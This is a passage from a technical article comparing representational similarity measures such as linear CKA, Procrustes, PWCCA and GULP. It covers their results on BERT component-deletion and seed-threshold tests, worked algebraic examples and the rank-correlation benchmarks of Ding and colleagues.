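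The seed distance alone is unlikely to decide the outcome, because the table shows opposite rankings on the two tests. A small seed distance helps a measure in both, so if nothing else mattered, the measure that did best on specificity would also do best on sensitivity. PWCCA has the largest seed distance relative to depth, which handicaps it in the second test, but it still detects the deletion first. CKA has the smallest relative seed distance and detects the deletion last.

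The threshold could instead be one that does not depend on seeds, such as the distance between two layers of the same network that are three layers apart. At layer 7, this distance is larger than the seed distance under CKA, so CKA would need even more deletion to reach it. Under Procrustes and PWCCA it is smaller than the seed distance, so both would detect the damage after less deletion, and the gap between them and CKA would widen. This argument may not hold for the last layer, where the deletion results come from, because the seed distance there may be larger relative to the distance between layers than it is at layer 7.

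The bunching of CKA's values close to 1 doesn't cause the failure either. Taking the square root of the distance or converting it to an angle preserves the inequality above, as a simple rescaling does, apart from small effects of averaging over several pairs of networks.

Small-sample bias is no better an explanation. Ding and colleagues used the uncorrected formula for CKA, so any bias lowers the threshold and makes deletions easier to detect. Correcting it would probably make CKA look worse.

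By CKA's measure, deleting all but about 20 of a BERT layer's 768 principal components changes the layer about as much as training from a different seed does. But the probe is far less accurate on the reduced layer. This is a failure of CKA if we care about what a probe can extract and if the two seeds are equivalent.

The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking because they depend on a lenient cut-off, the average distance between seeds. If the distances between pairs of seeds are spread evenly around their mean, about half of the pairs exceed the cut-off and would be false positives, so the specificity would be around 50 per cent. A stricter cut-off would be a distance that only one seed pair in twenty exceeds. Ten networks form 45 pairs, which is enough to estimate this distance roughly, though the pairs are not independent because each network appears in nine of them. With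 a stricter cut-off, every measure would detect the damage only after more principal components had been deleted.

The seed distance also depends on what the networks have learned. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of how training text affects similarity to the brain, reports the average CKA similarity between seeds for several groups of small language models. It was 0.90 for models trained on simple children's stories, 0.71 for models trained on Python code, and 0.67 for two networks with random, untrained weights. As distances, these are 0.10, 0.29 and 0.33. A deletion that moved a layer by 0.2 would count as detected in the story models but not in the Python models, even though CKA itself had not changed. The comparison uses only 243 sentences, and few inputs can inflate CKA, so these values may not carry over to other samples. But a detection threshold from BERT can't be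 used for other models.

### Are two seeds really equivalent?

Both tests assume that changing the seed does not matter, because the networks still make much the same predictions on familiar data. Ding and colleagues' probe results support this for BERT, since accuracy at each depth is similar across seeds.

More recent language models fit the assumption fairly well. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined fifty pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and used probes for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and working out which words refer to the same person. Training was largely stable across seeds, but there were some exceptions, so the networks that set the threshold could include an outlier by chance. With only a handful of seeds, one outlier would raise the average noticeably and make every measure look less sensitive.

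Networks with equal accuracy can also behave differently. Two classifiers that each label 80 per cent of film reviews correctly could disagree on as many as 40 per cent if they never got the same review wrong. Ding and colleagues later found that networks that agree on familiar inputs can still differ widely on unfamiliar ones. Some of the distance that a measure assigns to a pair of seeds may therefore reflect a real difference rather than noise.

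The equivalence also depends on training a new probe for each network. A probe trained on one seed would generally fail on the activations of another, because the same information lies along different directions. Ding and colleagues regard two networks as equivalent when a linear classifier can extract the same information from each. A researcher who wants to exchange parts between networks needs a stricter standard, under which a large distance between seeds may be correct.

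If seeds differ in ways that matter, PWCCA's large seed distance may be partly justified, and the specificity test is too strict. The case against CKA is harder to dismiss. Real differences between seeds would explain the high threshold, but the probe would still have lost more than half of its advantage over guessing while the CKA distance stayed below that threshold.

### Later tests on newer models

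A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that repeated the deletion test, with its seed threshold, on a language model from 2025 or 2026. The numbers for CKA, Procrustes and PWCCA in the table above come from one probing task and one layer of BERT, a small model by 2026 standards, so they can't be assumed to hold for other models, layers or tasks.

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) reports the most similar experiment. While studying whether two random halves of a layer's neurons represent the same inputs as similar, Raju reduced layers to their largest principal components, as Ding and colleagues did. He tested networks in seven domains, including language. CKA with the original layer rose towards its maximum as he kept more components. In a separate experiment, removing only the largest component lowered CKA to 0.27, a distance of 0.73, whereas on BERT the distance stayed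 below the threshold after 700 small components were removed. The data differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that CKA depends on a few large components. Raju compared each altered layer only with its own original, not with a second seed, so his CKA values don't show which deletions would count as detected.

Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, shows a similar dependence. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in the chat versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, CKA between layers closely follows the agreement of their top three components, but the pattern disappears with the top ten. This is a correlation across intact layers, and the study did not test whether removing a component lowers a probe's accuracy.

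*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) tests a different kind of damage. It prunes image classifiers by setting a share of their weights to zero, then compares each pruned network with the intact one. CKA often stayed above 0.8 with 40 per cent of the weights gone, while accuracy fell much more steeply, especially in Vision Transformers. Without a seed distance for the same networks, we can't tell whether a CKA of 0.8 is high, and so whether this is another failure of sensitivity. Between the story models above, 0.8 would have been unusually low, and the pruning would have counted as detected.

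The *ReSi* benchmark contains no deletion test, but three of its six tests use the same logic as the detection threshold. In one of them, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of five networks on labels that were correct, partly random or fully random, varying only the seed within each group. A good measure should find networks from the same group more similar than networks from different groups, so changing the labels should affect similarity more than changing the seed. On BERT with film reviews, CKA scored 0.59, Procrustes 0.49 and PWCCA 0.27, where 1 means perfect separation.

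This order is the reverse of the one in the deletion test, probably because training on random labels changes the whole layer, including the large components. CKA's insensitivity to small components then matters little, and the small distance it gives between networks that differ only in seed becomes an advantage. If so, CKA's failure on BERT is limited to damage in low-variance directions, and researchers who expect a different kind of change have less reason to avoid it. None of the three measures did well on BERT, but CKA separated the groups perfectly on ResNet18.

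Later authors have used these tests more often than the deletion test. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), for instance, uses *ReSi* to evaluate a new measure on BERT, its smaller variant ALBERT, and the 1.7-billion-parameter language model SmolLM2.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) also ran a test related to the seed-against-depth test. It computed CKA between all pairs of layers within a language model and repeated this for three seeds. The maps correlated above 0.99, so changing the seed barely altered which layers resembled each other. But it did not compare layers from different seeds, and the maps would be just as stable if every cross-seed distance were very large. Some of the models also started from blocks already trained on formal logic, so changing the seed could alter less.

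A proper repetition needs several copies of a model pretrained from different seeds, which takes a lot of compute for large models. In *ReSi*, the different SmolLM2 networks all started from one pretrained model, so their seeds affected only the fine-tuning. Because these networks share most of their training, they are probably more similar than independently pretrained ones. A threshold based on them would be lower, and that alone might make CKA appear more sensitive. The fifty runs of *PolyPythias* avoid this problem and would allow the test at five model sizes.

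Researchers can check the original results without training new models, because Ding and colleagues published their code as *sim metric*, together with 44.3 gigabytes of activations, distances and accuracy scores. The material belongs to their later benchmarks, but these cover all 12 layers of ten BERT models, with and without components deleted, so researchers can reconstruct both tests. Someone with a new measure can add it as a function and run it on the same data.

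## Why linear CKA misses small directions and CCA counts noise

The distance between a layer and a copy with some principal components deleted depends almost entirely on the layer's singular values. A few lines of algebra are therefore enough to calculate this distance for any layer, and they explain much of the BERT results.

### What each measure returns after a deletion

Let $s_i$ be the singular values of the full layer $A = U\Sigma V^\top$, and let $\hat A$ be the layer after the deletion. Each row of $\hat A$ is a row of $V^\top$ multiplied by its singular value. Because the rows of $V^\top$ are orthogonal, $A\hat A^\top$ has a singular value of $s_i^2$ for each component kept and 0 for each one deleted.

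Linear CKA squares these singular values and adds them up, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} s_i^4}{\sqrt{\sum_{\text{all}} s_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_{\text{kept}} s_i^4}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} s_i^4}{\sum_{\text{all}} s_i^4}} .$$

The Procrustes distance adds them up without squaring. After both layers have been normalised, it is

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(A,\hat A)=2\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} s_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} s_i^2}}\right),$$

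where the fraction is the share of the variance kept.

For mean CCA, with the full layer as $A$, the distance is simply the share of components deleted, whatever their size.

PWCCA has no equally simple formula because its weights depend on how each component is spread over the neurons. If the components are spread equally widely and we take them as the canonical directions, the weight of component $i$ is proportional to $s_i$.

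The variance along a component is proportional to $s_i^2$. CKA thus weights each component by the square of its variance, Procrustes by its variance, and PWCCA by roughly the square root of its variance. Mean CCA weights all components equally.

In this example, a layer has four principal components with variances 100, 10, 1 and 1, and only the fourth carries the label a probe has to predict. The variances sum to 112 and their squares to 10,102. The table gives the distance between the full layer and copies of it with various components deleted.

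| Deleted | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Mean CCA | Can a probe read the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth component (variance 1) | 0.00005 | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.25 | no |
| Third and fourth | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.50 | no |
| Second (variance 10) | 0.005 | 0.091 | 0.21 | 0.25 | yes |
| First (variance 100) | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.66 | 0.25 | yes |

The CKA, Procrustes and PWCCA distances are largest when the first component is deleted, even though the probe doesn't need it. Mean CCA returns 0.25 whichever single component is deleted, so it can't distinguish the harmful deletion from the harmless ones. If the first component carried the label instead, CKA would appear to work very well, with a distance of 0.90 for the harmful deletion and at most 0.005 for the others. None of the measures uses the labels. Each applies a fixed weighting by variance, and it does well when that weighting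 happens to suit the task.

The gap between the measures is large in wide layers too. Suppose a layer has 768 components and the variance of component $i$ is proportional to $1/i$. On BERT, CKA detected the damage when 97 per cent of the components had been deleted. Deleting the same share here would leave 23 components and give a CKA distance of only 0.013, compared with 0.56 for Procrustes and 0.97 for mean CCA. BERT's variances need not follow this pattern, but any layer with a few large components and many small ones gives the same ordering of the three distances.

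*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports similarly late detection for an image classifier. It repeated the deletion test on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, again using the distance between random initialisations as the threshold. On average over the first and last layers, CKA detected the deletion once 99 per cent of the components were gone. RTD, which compares the topology of the two clouds of points, detected it at 96 per cent, and NSA, the measure the paper proposes, at 90.25 per cent. The paper assumes that a good measure should be robust to the loss of low-variance components. By that standard, a late response to small components is partly desirable, and the cat-and-dog axis from the earlier example would count as expendable.

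### A deletion experiment without labels

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Raju deleted components starting with the largest. He built synthetic layers with randomly oriented components and singular values $s_i = 100/i$ (100, 50, 33.3 and so on). Removing the first component lowered CKA from 1.0 to 0.273, removing two lowered it to 0.136 and removing three to 0.083, close to the 0.276, 0.135 and 0.083 predicted by the CKA formula. CKA falls so sharply after a single deletion because the first component holds about 92 per cent of the sum of $s_i^4$, though only about 61 per cent of the variance.

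Raju's Procrustes values need correcting. He lists a similarity of 0.389 after the first deletion, which is the share of the variance kept. But his definition normalises both layers, so the similarity should be the square root of that share, about 0.62. Procrustes would then respond much less sharply than CKA, although the two look alike in the printed values.

He also added noise to only the small components. The top 34 of this layer's 512 dimensions accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, and the noise went into the other 478. CKA stayed above 0.999 at noise levels up to 0.01 and was still above 0.99 at 0.05. It fell below 0.95 at 0.20 and approached zero at levels of about 1.0 and above. CKA weights directions by their variance, so it does respond to the small components once the noise is strong enough to give them high variance.

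The experiments confirm how CKA weights components, but they can't show whether the weighting is appropriate, because the synthetic inputs have no labels and neither experiment trained a probe. They therefore don't establish that the fall to 0.27 reflects good sensitivity or that the steady 0.999 reflects good specificity. That fall would be a false alarm if the largest component encoded something irrelevant, such as overall brightness. If the tail held the distinction between cats and dogs, CKA might stay at 0.999 even as some of that distinction was lost. Raju draws a similarly narrow conclusion and does not claim that either CKA or his own stability measure gives a more complete account of the layer.

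### Two seeds with different noise

The same weights determine the seed distance. Let a second network have the four variances from the example, and let it share the first two directions exactly. In both networks the other two directions now hold only noise, independent of the noise in the other network. With many inputs, independent noise is almost uncorrelated, so only the two shared directions contribute to $AB^\top$. The distances are

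$$d_{\mathrm{CKA}} = 1-\frac{10{,}100}{10{,}102}\approx 0.0002,\qquad d_{\mathrm{Proc}} = 2\left(1-\frac{110}{112}\right)\approx 0.036,\qquad d_{\bar\rho}=\frac{2}{4}=0.5 .$$

Mean CCA is 0.5 between seeds, the same value as when the last two components were deleted along with the label. The change of seed is harmless and the deletion destroys everything the probe needs, but both remove the agreement along two of the four directions. This is why CCA is sensitive to small components and also has poor specificity across seeds. CKA shows almost no difference in either case, which is correct for the seeds but wrong for the deletion.

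For CKA and Procrustes, the seed distance is about twice the deletion distance, because the second network's noise adds to the mismatch, while a deleted component is only absent. If the distance between these two seeds were the threshold, neither measure would detect the loss of the label, and mean CCA would exactly equal its threshold. All three would detect the damage only after the second component was deleted too.

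This version of the example therefore doesn't reproduce the wide gaps between the measures on BERT. The missing ingredient is probably imperfect agreement along the large directions. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the two seeds along component $i$, and the components otherwise line up, then

$$d_{\mathrm{CKA}}=1-\frac{\sum_i s_i^4\rho_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^4},\qquad d_{\mathrm{Proc}}=2\left(1-\frac{\sum_i s_i^2\rho_i}{\sum_i s_i^2}\right),\qquad d_{\bar\rho}=1-\frac1p\sum_i\rho_i .$$

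Suppose the two large directions correlate at 0.98 instead of 1, while the noise stays independent. The next table compares the resulting thresholds with the effect of deleting all but the largest component.

| Measure | Threshold from the two seeds | Distance after deleting three of four components | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.040 | 0.005 | no |
| Procrustes | 0.075 | 0.110 | yes |
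| Mean CCA | 0.51 | 0.75 | yes |

Under CKA, a slight disagreement between seeds along the largest direction outweighs the complete loss of the other three, so CKA does not detect the deletion while the largest component remains. This would explain why CKA crossed its threshold so late on BERT, but confirming it would require measuring the correlation between BERT's seeds for each component.

Cloos and colleagues obtained the same weights by replacing one component of a dataset with random noise of equal variance. The resulting drop in CKA grows with the square of the component's variance. The drop in Normalized Bures Similarity, which equals 1 minus half the Procrustes distance defined here, is proportional to the variance. Their scores on five sets of recordings from monkeys closely followed these predictions.

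They also tested whether anything besides variance matters. When they adjusted random noise to resemble a set of recordings, the noise took on the component with the most variance first, and the smaller components only at higher similarity scores. They then repeated the test with random numbers that had the same variance along each component as the recordings but no biological content. The score needed to capture each component was nearly the same as before. The order in which a measure captures components thus depends on how the variance is distributed, and hardly at all on what the components encode.

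Cloos and colleagues point out that converting Procrustes to an angle makes it more responsive to small components. In the example, losing the last two components gives an angular distance of 0.085, compared with 0.018 before the conversion. This helps in reading the raw values, but not in a test with a seed threshold.

### Same directions, different sizes

Ding and colleagues explain the measures' behaviour with a simpler case, in which $A$ and $B$ have the same singular vectors and differ only in their singular values, $a_i$ and $b_i$. The Procrustes distance is then $\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2$, an ordinary sum of squared differences. The CKA similarity is

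$$\frac{\sum_i a_i^2 b_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^4}},$$

which the largest values dominate. Every distance in the CCA family is 0, however much the singular values differ, as long as none of them is zero.

In the four-component layer, doubling the activations along the fourth component raises its variance from 1 to 4. Between the original and rescaled layers, the CKA distance is 0.0004, the Procrustes distance is 0.009, and the CCA distances are 0.

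Ding and colleagues think this invariance likely explains why CCA places two layers of one network closer together than two networks trained from different seeds, though they did not test this explanation separately. A new seed changes the noise, mostly in the unimportant components, and CCA counts that change in full. Successive layers of one network may rescale those components but tend to preserve them, and CCA is unaffected by the rescaling.

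The deletion test also behaves oddly in this case. Shrinking the fourth component to a thousandth of its size leaves the CCA distance at 0, but deleting it raises the distance to 0.25. After the shrinking, a probe with no penalty on large weights could still decode the label, as in the tripled-neuron example, but a probe with such a penalty would fail to decode it long before the component reached zero. Whether a small direction still carries usable information therefore depends on how strongly the probe penalizes large weights.

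### Similarity as agreement between decoders

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA and CCA both measure how well linear decoders trained on the two representations agree, averaged over many tasks. The measures differ in how they penalise the decoders.

A task is a list $z$ of $n$ numbers, one target for each input. The decoder multiplies the activations by weights $w$ and produces the readout $A^\top w$. Its weights maximise

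$$\frac1n z^\top A^\top w-\frac12 w^\top G\,w,\qquad G = aC+bI,$$

where $C = AA^\top/n$ is the covariance matrix of the neurons. The first term rewards agreement with the target. In the second, $a$ sets the penalty on a strong readout and $b$ the penalty on large weights. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. Setting the gradient to zero gives the weights $w^* = \frac1n G^{-1}Az$.
2. The readout is therefore $K_A z$, with $K_A=\frac1n A^\top G^{-1}A$. The other network's readout is $K_B z$.
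3. The dot product of the two readouts, $z^\top K_A K_B z$, measures how well the decoders agree on this task.
4. If the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average agreement over tasks is $\mathrm{tr}(K_A K_B)$.

With $a=0$, $K_A$ is proportional to $A^\top A$, the matrix of dot products between inputs. Normalizing the average agreement by each network's agreement with itself then gives exactly linear CKA. If the layers have equal width, the same calculation with $a=1$ and $b=0$ gives the average squared canonical correlation.

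The weighting by variance follows from the penalty. Let $c_i$ be the variance along component $i$. When the target lies along that component, the decoder returns the target multiplied by

$$g_i=\frac{c_i}{a\,c_i+b}.$$

In CKA, $g_i$ is proportional to the variance, so the decoder weights the largest direction of the example layer 100 times as heavily as the smallest. In CCA, $g_i$ is 1 for every component.

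Unlike the probes that researchers normally train, the CKA decoder corresponds to ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) in the limit of a very strong penalty. A probe with a weak penalty is closer to the CCA decoder, which may partly explain why PWCCA responded first to the deletions on BERT.

An average over tasks can hide the loss of one task in two ways. In the four-component layer, if the target is the label along the fourth component, deleting that component makes the readout from the reduced layer zero, so the two decoders no longer agree on this task at all. CKA is still 0.99995, because the decoder's original readout of the label was so weak that the task accounted for only one part in 10,102 of the total. CCA weights all directions equally, but it then averages the loss of one direction over all of them. In a layer of 768 components, losing the single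 direction that carries the label gives a mean CCA distance of 1/768, or 0.0013.

Targets that are uncorrelated between inputs are in effect random labels, so two photographs of dogs are no more likely to share a label than a photograph of a dog and one of a cat. In the tasks that networks learn, similar inputs usually do share a label. A high average over random labellings is therefore only indirect evidence about the few labellings that a network's users care about.

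Instead of averaging over tasks, one could look for the task with the lowest agreement. Harvey and colleagues show that the lowest possible agreement on any target of length 1 is the smallest eigenvalue of $\frac12(K_AK_B+K_BK_A)$. But this value is a poor test for differences between layers, because it can never exceed 0, even when the layers are identical. The representations are centred, so if a target is the same for every input, the readout of a decoder without an offset is zero. Finding the task on which the two readouts differ most would be more informative.

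The Procrustes distance has no exact counterpart among these averages, but Harvey and colleagues prove a bound. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the decoders' readouts differ little on average. The converse holds only for representations with a low participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the variance occupies:

$$\mathcal R=\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

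For the four-component layer this is about 1.24, so by this count the layer has little more than one dimension. The bound agrees with a result of Cloos and colleagues, who adjusted artificial data to reach different combinations of scores against one monkey dataset. A high Procrustes similarity required a high CKA, but data with a high CKA could still have a much lower Procrustes similarity.

### GULP and random labels

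Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, start from the task on which predictions differ most. They fit a ridge regression to each representation, with penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the weights, and compare the two sets of predictions. The distance is defined by the target, among all targets up to a fixed size, that makes the predictions differ most. Their formula for computing it is, in the notation above,

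$$d_\lambda^2(A,B)=\|K_A-K_B\|_F^2,\qquad G=C+\lambda I .$$

The formula gives an upper bound on the worst case in the definition, because Boix-Adserà and colleagues derive it by treating the maximum over targets of an average over inputs as if it were an average of separate maxima. In the deletion example, with no penalty and two components deleted, the worst single target gives a squared difference of 1, but the formula gives 2 because it adds the losses along both directions. A small value still guarantees similar predictions on every target of the allowed size, but a large value may come from many small differences. Harvey and colleagues interpret the same formula as the average squared difference over random targets.

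Changing the penalty $\lambda$ moves the measure between CCA and CKA. After normalisation, the four components of the example account for about 89, 9, 0.9 and 0.9 per cent of the variance. For a target along each component, the table shows the fraction that the regression recovers.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Component with 89% of the variance | Component with 9% | Component with 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
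| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.009 |

With no penalty and layers of equal width, the squared distance is mean squared CCA on a different scale. With a large penalty, each component's fraction becomes nearly proportional to its variance, as in CKA. A penalty in between can keep a component with 1 per cent of the variance while mostly removing one with 0.001 per cent.

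The choice of $\lambda$ can change the conclusions. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained networks of different widths and depths on handwritten digits and mapped the distances between their final hidden layers. With $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the distances depended largely on the rank of the activations, so wide, shallow networks appeared most different from the other networks and from each other. With $\lambda = 0.01$, networks of the same depth clustered together, and the wider ones looked more alike.

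Small penalties also need more data. The bound on the estimate's error grows as $1/\lambda^3$ and shrinks only with the square root of the number of inputs, so reducing $\lambda$ by a factor of ten would take a million times as many inputs to keep the same bound. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but estimates from limited samples are least reliable in small directions.

To check that the distance predicts how regressions behave, Boix-Adserà and colleagues ran a test with random labels:

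1. They took 37 pretrained image classifiers and computed the distances between all 666 pairs, using 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
2. They gave each of 5,000 images a random number as its label and fitted a ridge regression to those labels from each network's representation.
3. For every pair of networks, they measured how much the two regressions' predictions differed on 3,000 test images.
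4. They computed the rank correlation between these differences and each distance, averaged over ten trials.

At every regression penalty tested, the GULP distance with the same penalty had the best correlation, ahead of CKA, CCA and PWCCA.

This support is weaker than it seems, because the test was bound to favour GULP. The formula averages over random labels like those used in the test, and the regression used the same penalty as the distance. The test does establish that the estimates are accurate enough to be useful and that one random task behaves much like the average of all of them. But a random label has a small part along every direction, so a distance can predict performance on random labels well and still miss the loss of a task whose label lies along a single direction, as in the four-component example.

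In preliminary experiments, Boix-Adserà and colleagues also found that GULP no longer predicted the differences when they replaced linear regression with the logistic regression used for probes. The guarantee applies to predicted numbers, whereas a classifier's accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary each input falls. A small change in predictions near the boundary can therefore flip many labels, even though a larger change far from it may flip none.

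A researcher who knows which tasks matter can include them in the measure. If $K_z$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the chosen targets, the average agreement becomes $\mathrm{tr}(K_AK_zK_B)$. In the four-component layer, if the only target is the label along the fourth component, deleting that component reduces the agreement to zero with either the CKA or the CCA penalty. Like any probe, the measure then depends on the researcher choosing the right tasks.

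Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2025), in *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding*, tried this with brain recordings. They used one person's responses in the visual area V4 to 1,000 photographs as the targets, and compared 56 image networks and several other people by how similarly they decoded those responses. The resulting similarity scores grouped the trained networks much as CKA did. They also searched for the single target on which AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the person's V4 agreed least. That target sorted the photographs roughly by colour or by content, which suggests what kind of information the two represent differently. But a target with one free value per photograph can also fit noise in the recordings, so the pattern would need to be checked on new photographs.

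## From pass or fail to rank correlation with accuracy

The deletion test reduces each distance to a pass or fail, and its threshold treats every difference between seeds as noise. Ding and colleagues then dropped the threshold and tested whether a measure's distances increase with differences in the networks' accuracy.

They call the number that stands for function, either probe accuracy or accuracy on inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution accuracy), a functionality. The procedure has four steps:

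1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some chosen respect, such as seed or layer.
2. Take the most accurate one as the reference.
3. For every representation in the set, compute its distance from the reference and its accuracy gap, the difference between its accuracy and the reference's.
4. Rank the representations by distance, rank them again by gap, and correlate the two rankings.

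For $n$ representations without ties, the two usual coefficients are

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},\qquad \tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

In Spearman's $\rho$, $r_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of representation $i$. In Kendall's $\tau$, $C$ is the number of pairs of representations that have the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number that have opposite orders. Both coefficients are 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

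Only the order of the distances matters, so rescaling a measure doesn't affect the result here either. But unlike the deletion test, this procedure penalises a measure that reacts too early. If a measure assigns a large distance to a representation that works as well as the reference, it ranks that representation in the wrong place, which lowers the correlation.

### Five invented representations

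Suppose a researcher has five representations from two networks. Measure X responds mostly to depth and measure Y mostly to the seed.

| Representation | Seed | Layer | Probe accuracy | Accuracy gap | Distance under X | Distance under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | first | 12 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | second | 12 | 79% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | first | 9 | 74% | 6 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
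| 4 | second | 9 | 72% | 8 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 5 | first | 4 | 60% | 20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The distances under X rise in the same order as the gaps, so both coefficients are 1. Under Y the order from nearest to farthest is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The rank differences for representations 1 to 5 are 0, 2, −1, 1 and −2. Their squares sum to 10, so $\rho = 1 - 60/120 = 0.5$. Seven of the ten pairs have the same order in both rankings and three have opposite orders, so $\tau = 0.4$.

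A value of 0.5 overstates how well Y tracks accuracy, since Y puts a representation with a gap of 20 points closer to the reference than one with a gap of 1 point. The value is this high because the reference, which has distance 0 and gap 0 under every measure, always comes first in both rankings. Without it, both coefficients for Y would be 0. For a measure unrelated to accuracy, including the reference raises the expected $\rho$ to $3/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for five representations and 0.03 for a hundred. The procedure Ding and colleagues describe keeps the reference in the set, so a correlation of 0.03 among a hundred networks is no better than chance.

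### The four benchmarks

Ding and colleagues applied the procedure to four groups of networks. The table gives the Spearman correlations, averaged over layers when a benchmark covers several layers separately.

| What varies | Representations | Functionality | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining seed and layer, BERT base | 120 | QNLI probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
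| | 120 | SST-2 probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| 1. Training seed and layer, ResNet-14 | 70 | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| | 70 | SVHN probe | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| 2. Pretraining seed and deleted components, BERT base | 140 at each of 5 layers | SST-2 probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| 3. Fine-tuning seed, BERT base | 100 at each of 12 layers | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
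| 4. Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT medium | 100 at each of 8 layers | Antonymy stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| | 100 at each of 8 layers | Numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| 4. Training seed, ResNet-14 | 100 at each of 14 layers, for 19 corruptions | Accuracy on CIFAR-10C | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

PWCCA has no values for the image classifiers because their layers have more neurons than there were inputs. The CIFAR-10C values are the averages from the appendix. The main results table appears to swap two of these averages, printing CKA's Spearman value of 0.057 as Kendall's $\tau$ for Procrustes.

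Ding and colleagues expected correlations well below 1, because a distance reflects every kind of difference between two representations and a functionality captures only one. They looked for a measure that does consistently well, and found that Procrustes does. It came first in one of the six language rows, the Antonymy test, and second in the other five. Its average correlation over the six was 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. These averages are close, so the case for Procrustes is that it never came last.

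They also write that PWCCA did far better than mean CCA, the plain average of the canonical correlations, but their appendix supports this only for component deletion, where PWCCA scored 0.870 and mean CCA about 0.75. On layer depth, mean CCA scored 0.849 against PWCCA's 0.763 for the QNLI probe, and it was also slightly ahead on HANS. Weighting the directions by how much of the activations they account for therefore helped much less broadly than the main text suggests.

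### Layer depth

The first benchmark is a quantitative version of the seed-against-depth test. The 120 representations are the 12 layers of ten BERT base models pretrained with different seeds. One probe classifies film reviews (SST-2), and the other decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). Since probe accuracy depends mostly on depth, a measure scores well if its distances also depend mostly on depth. PWCCA, which had failed the seed-against-depth test, came last with both probes.

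The high correlations here are easier to reach than they look. If accuracy rises steadily with depth, even a distance that ignores the activations and just counts the layers between two representations would correlate strongly with the accuracy gap. A score near 0.9 therefore shows that variation between seeds does not hide the effect of depth, but it does not establish whether the measure can detect a functional difference between two representations at the same depth.

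For the image classifiers, the set contained the 14 layers of each of five ResNet-14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The probes classified images into the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 or classified digits in photographs of house numbers (SVHN). CKA scored slightly higher on Spearman's $\rho$, but Procrustes scored slightly higher on Kendall's $\tau$ (0.376 against 0.359 on CIFAR-100), so these results don't favour either measure.

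### Component deletion

For the second benchmark, Ding and colleagues took one layer from each of ten BERT base models and made 14 versions of it by deleting between 0 and 767 of its smallest principal components. They did this for each layer from 8 to 12, leaving out earlier layers because probes on them did little better than guessing. Among the three main measures, CKA had the lowest correlation with probe accuracy at all five layers and PWCCA had the highest, though Procrustes was always close behind PWCCA. At the last layer, the correlations were 0.955 for PWCCA, 0.932 for Procrustes and 0.766 for CKA.

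This test measures something slightly different from the deletion test, although it looks like the same test on a finer scale. The deletion formulas imply that, for every measure, the distance between an intact layer and its own reduced versions rises with each deletion. When the reference is an intact layer, all the measures therefore put the 14 versions from its own network in the same order. These versions form 91 of the 9,730 pairs in the set, so the measures can differ only in the remaining 99 per cent of pairs, each of which includes at least one representation from another seed.

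The detection thresholds from the earlier test suggest where CKA goes wrong. The CKA distance between the last layer and a copy with components deleted stays below the average seed distance until about 745 components are gone. Nine of the copies have fewer deletions than that, so CKA would place all nine closer to the reference than a typical intact layer from another network, even though a probe on the most damaged of them is much less accurate. The same happens with about seven copies for Procrustes and four for PWCCA.

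Deleting components can bring a layer from another seed closer to the reference. In the four-component example, where the two small directions held unrelated noise in each network, deleting them from one network halves the distance, from 0.0002 to 0.0001 under CKA and from 0.036 to 0.018 under Procrustes. Neither network loses any information, so the shorter distance is harmless. But the correlation then depends on how a measure responds to a change of seed as well as to deletion, and a low correlation could come from either.

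### Seeds that change what a network does

The first specificity test counted any distance between seeds against a measure. The third benchmark makes that assumption doubtful.

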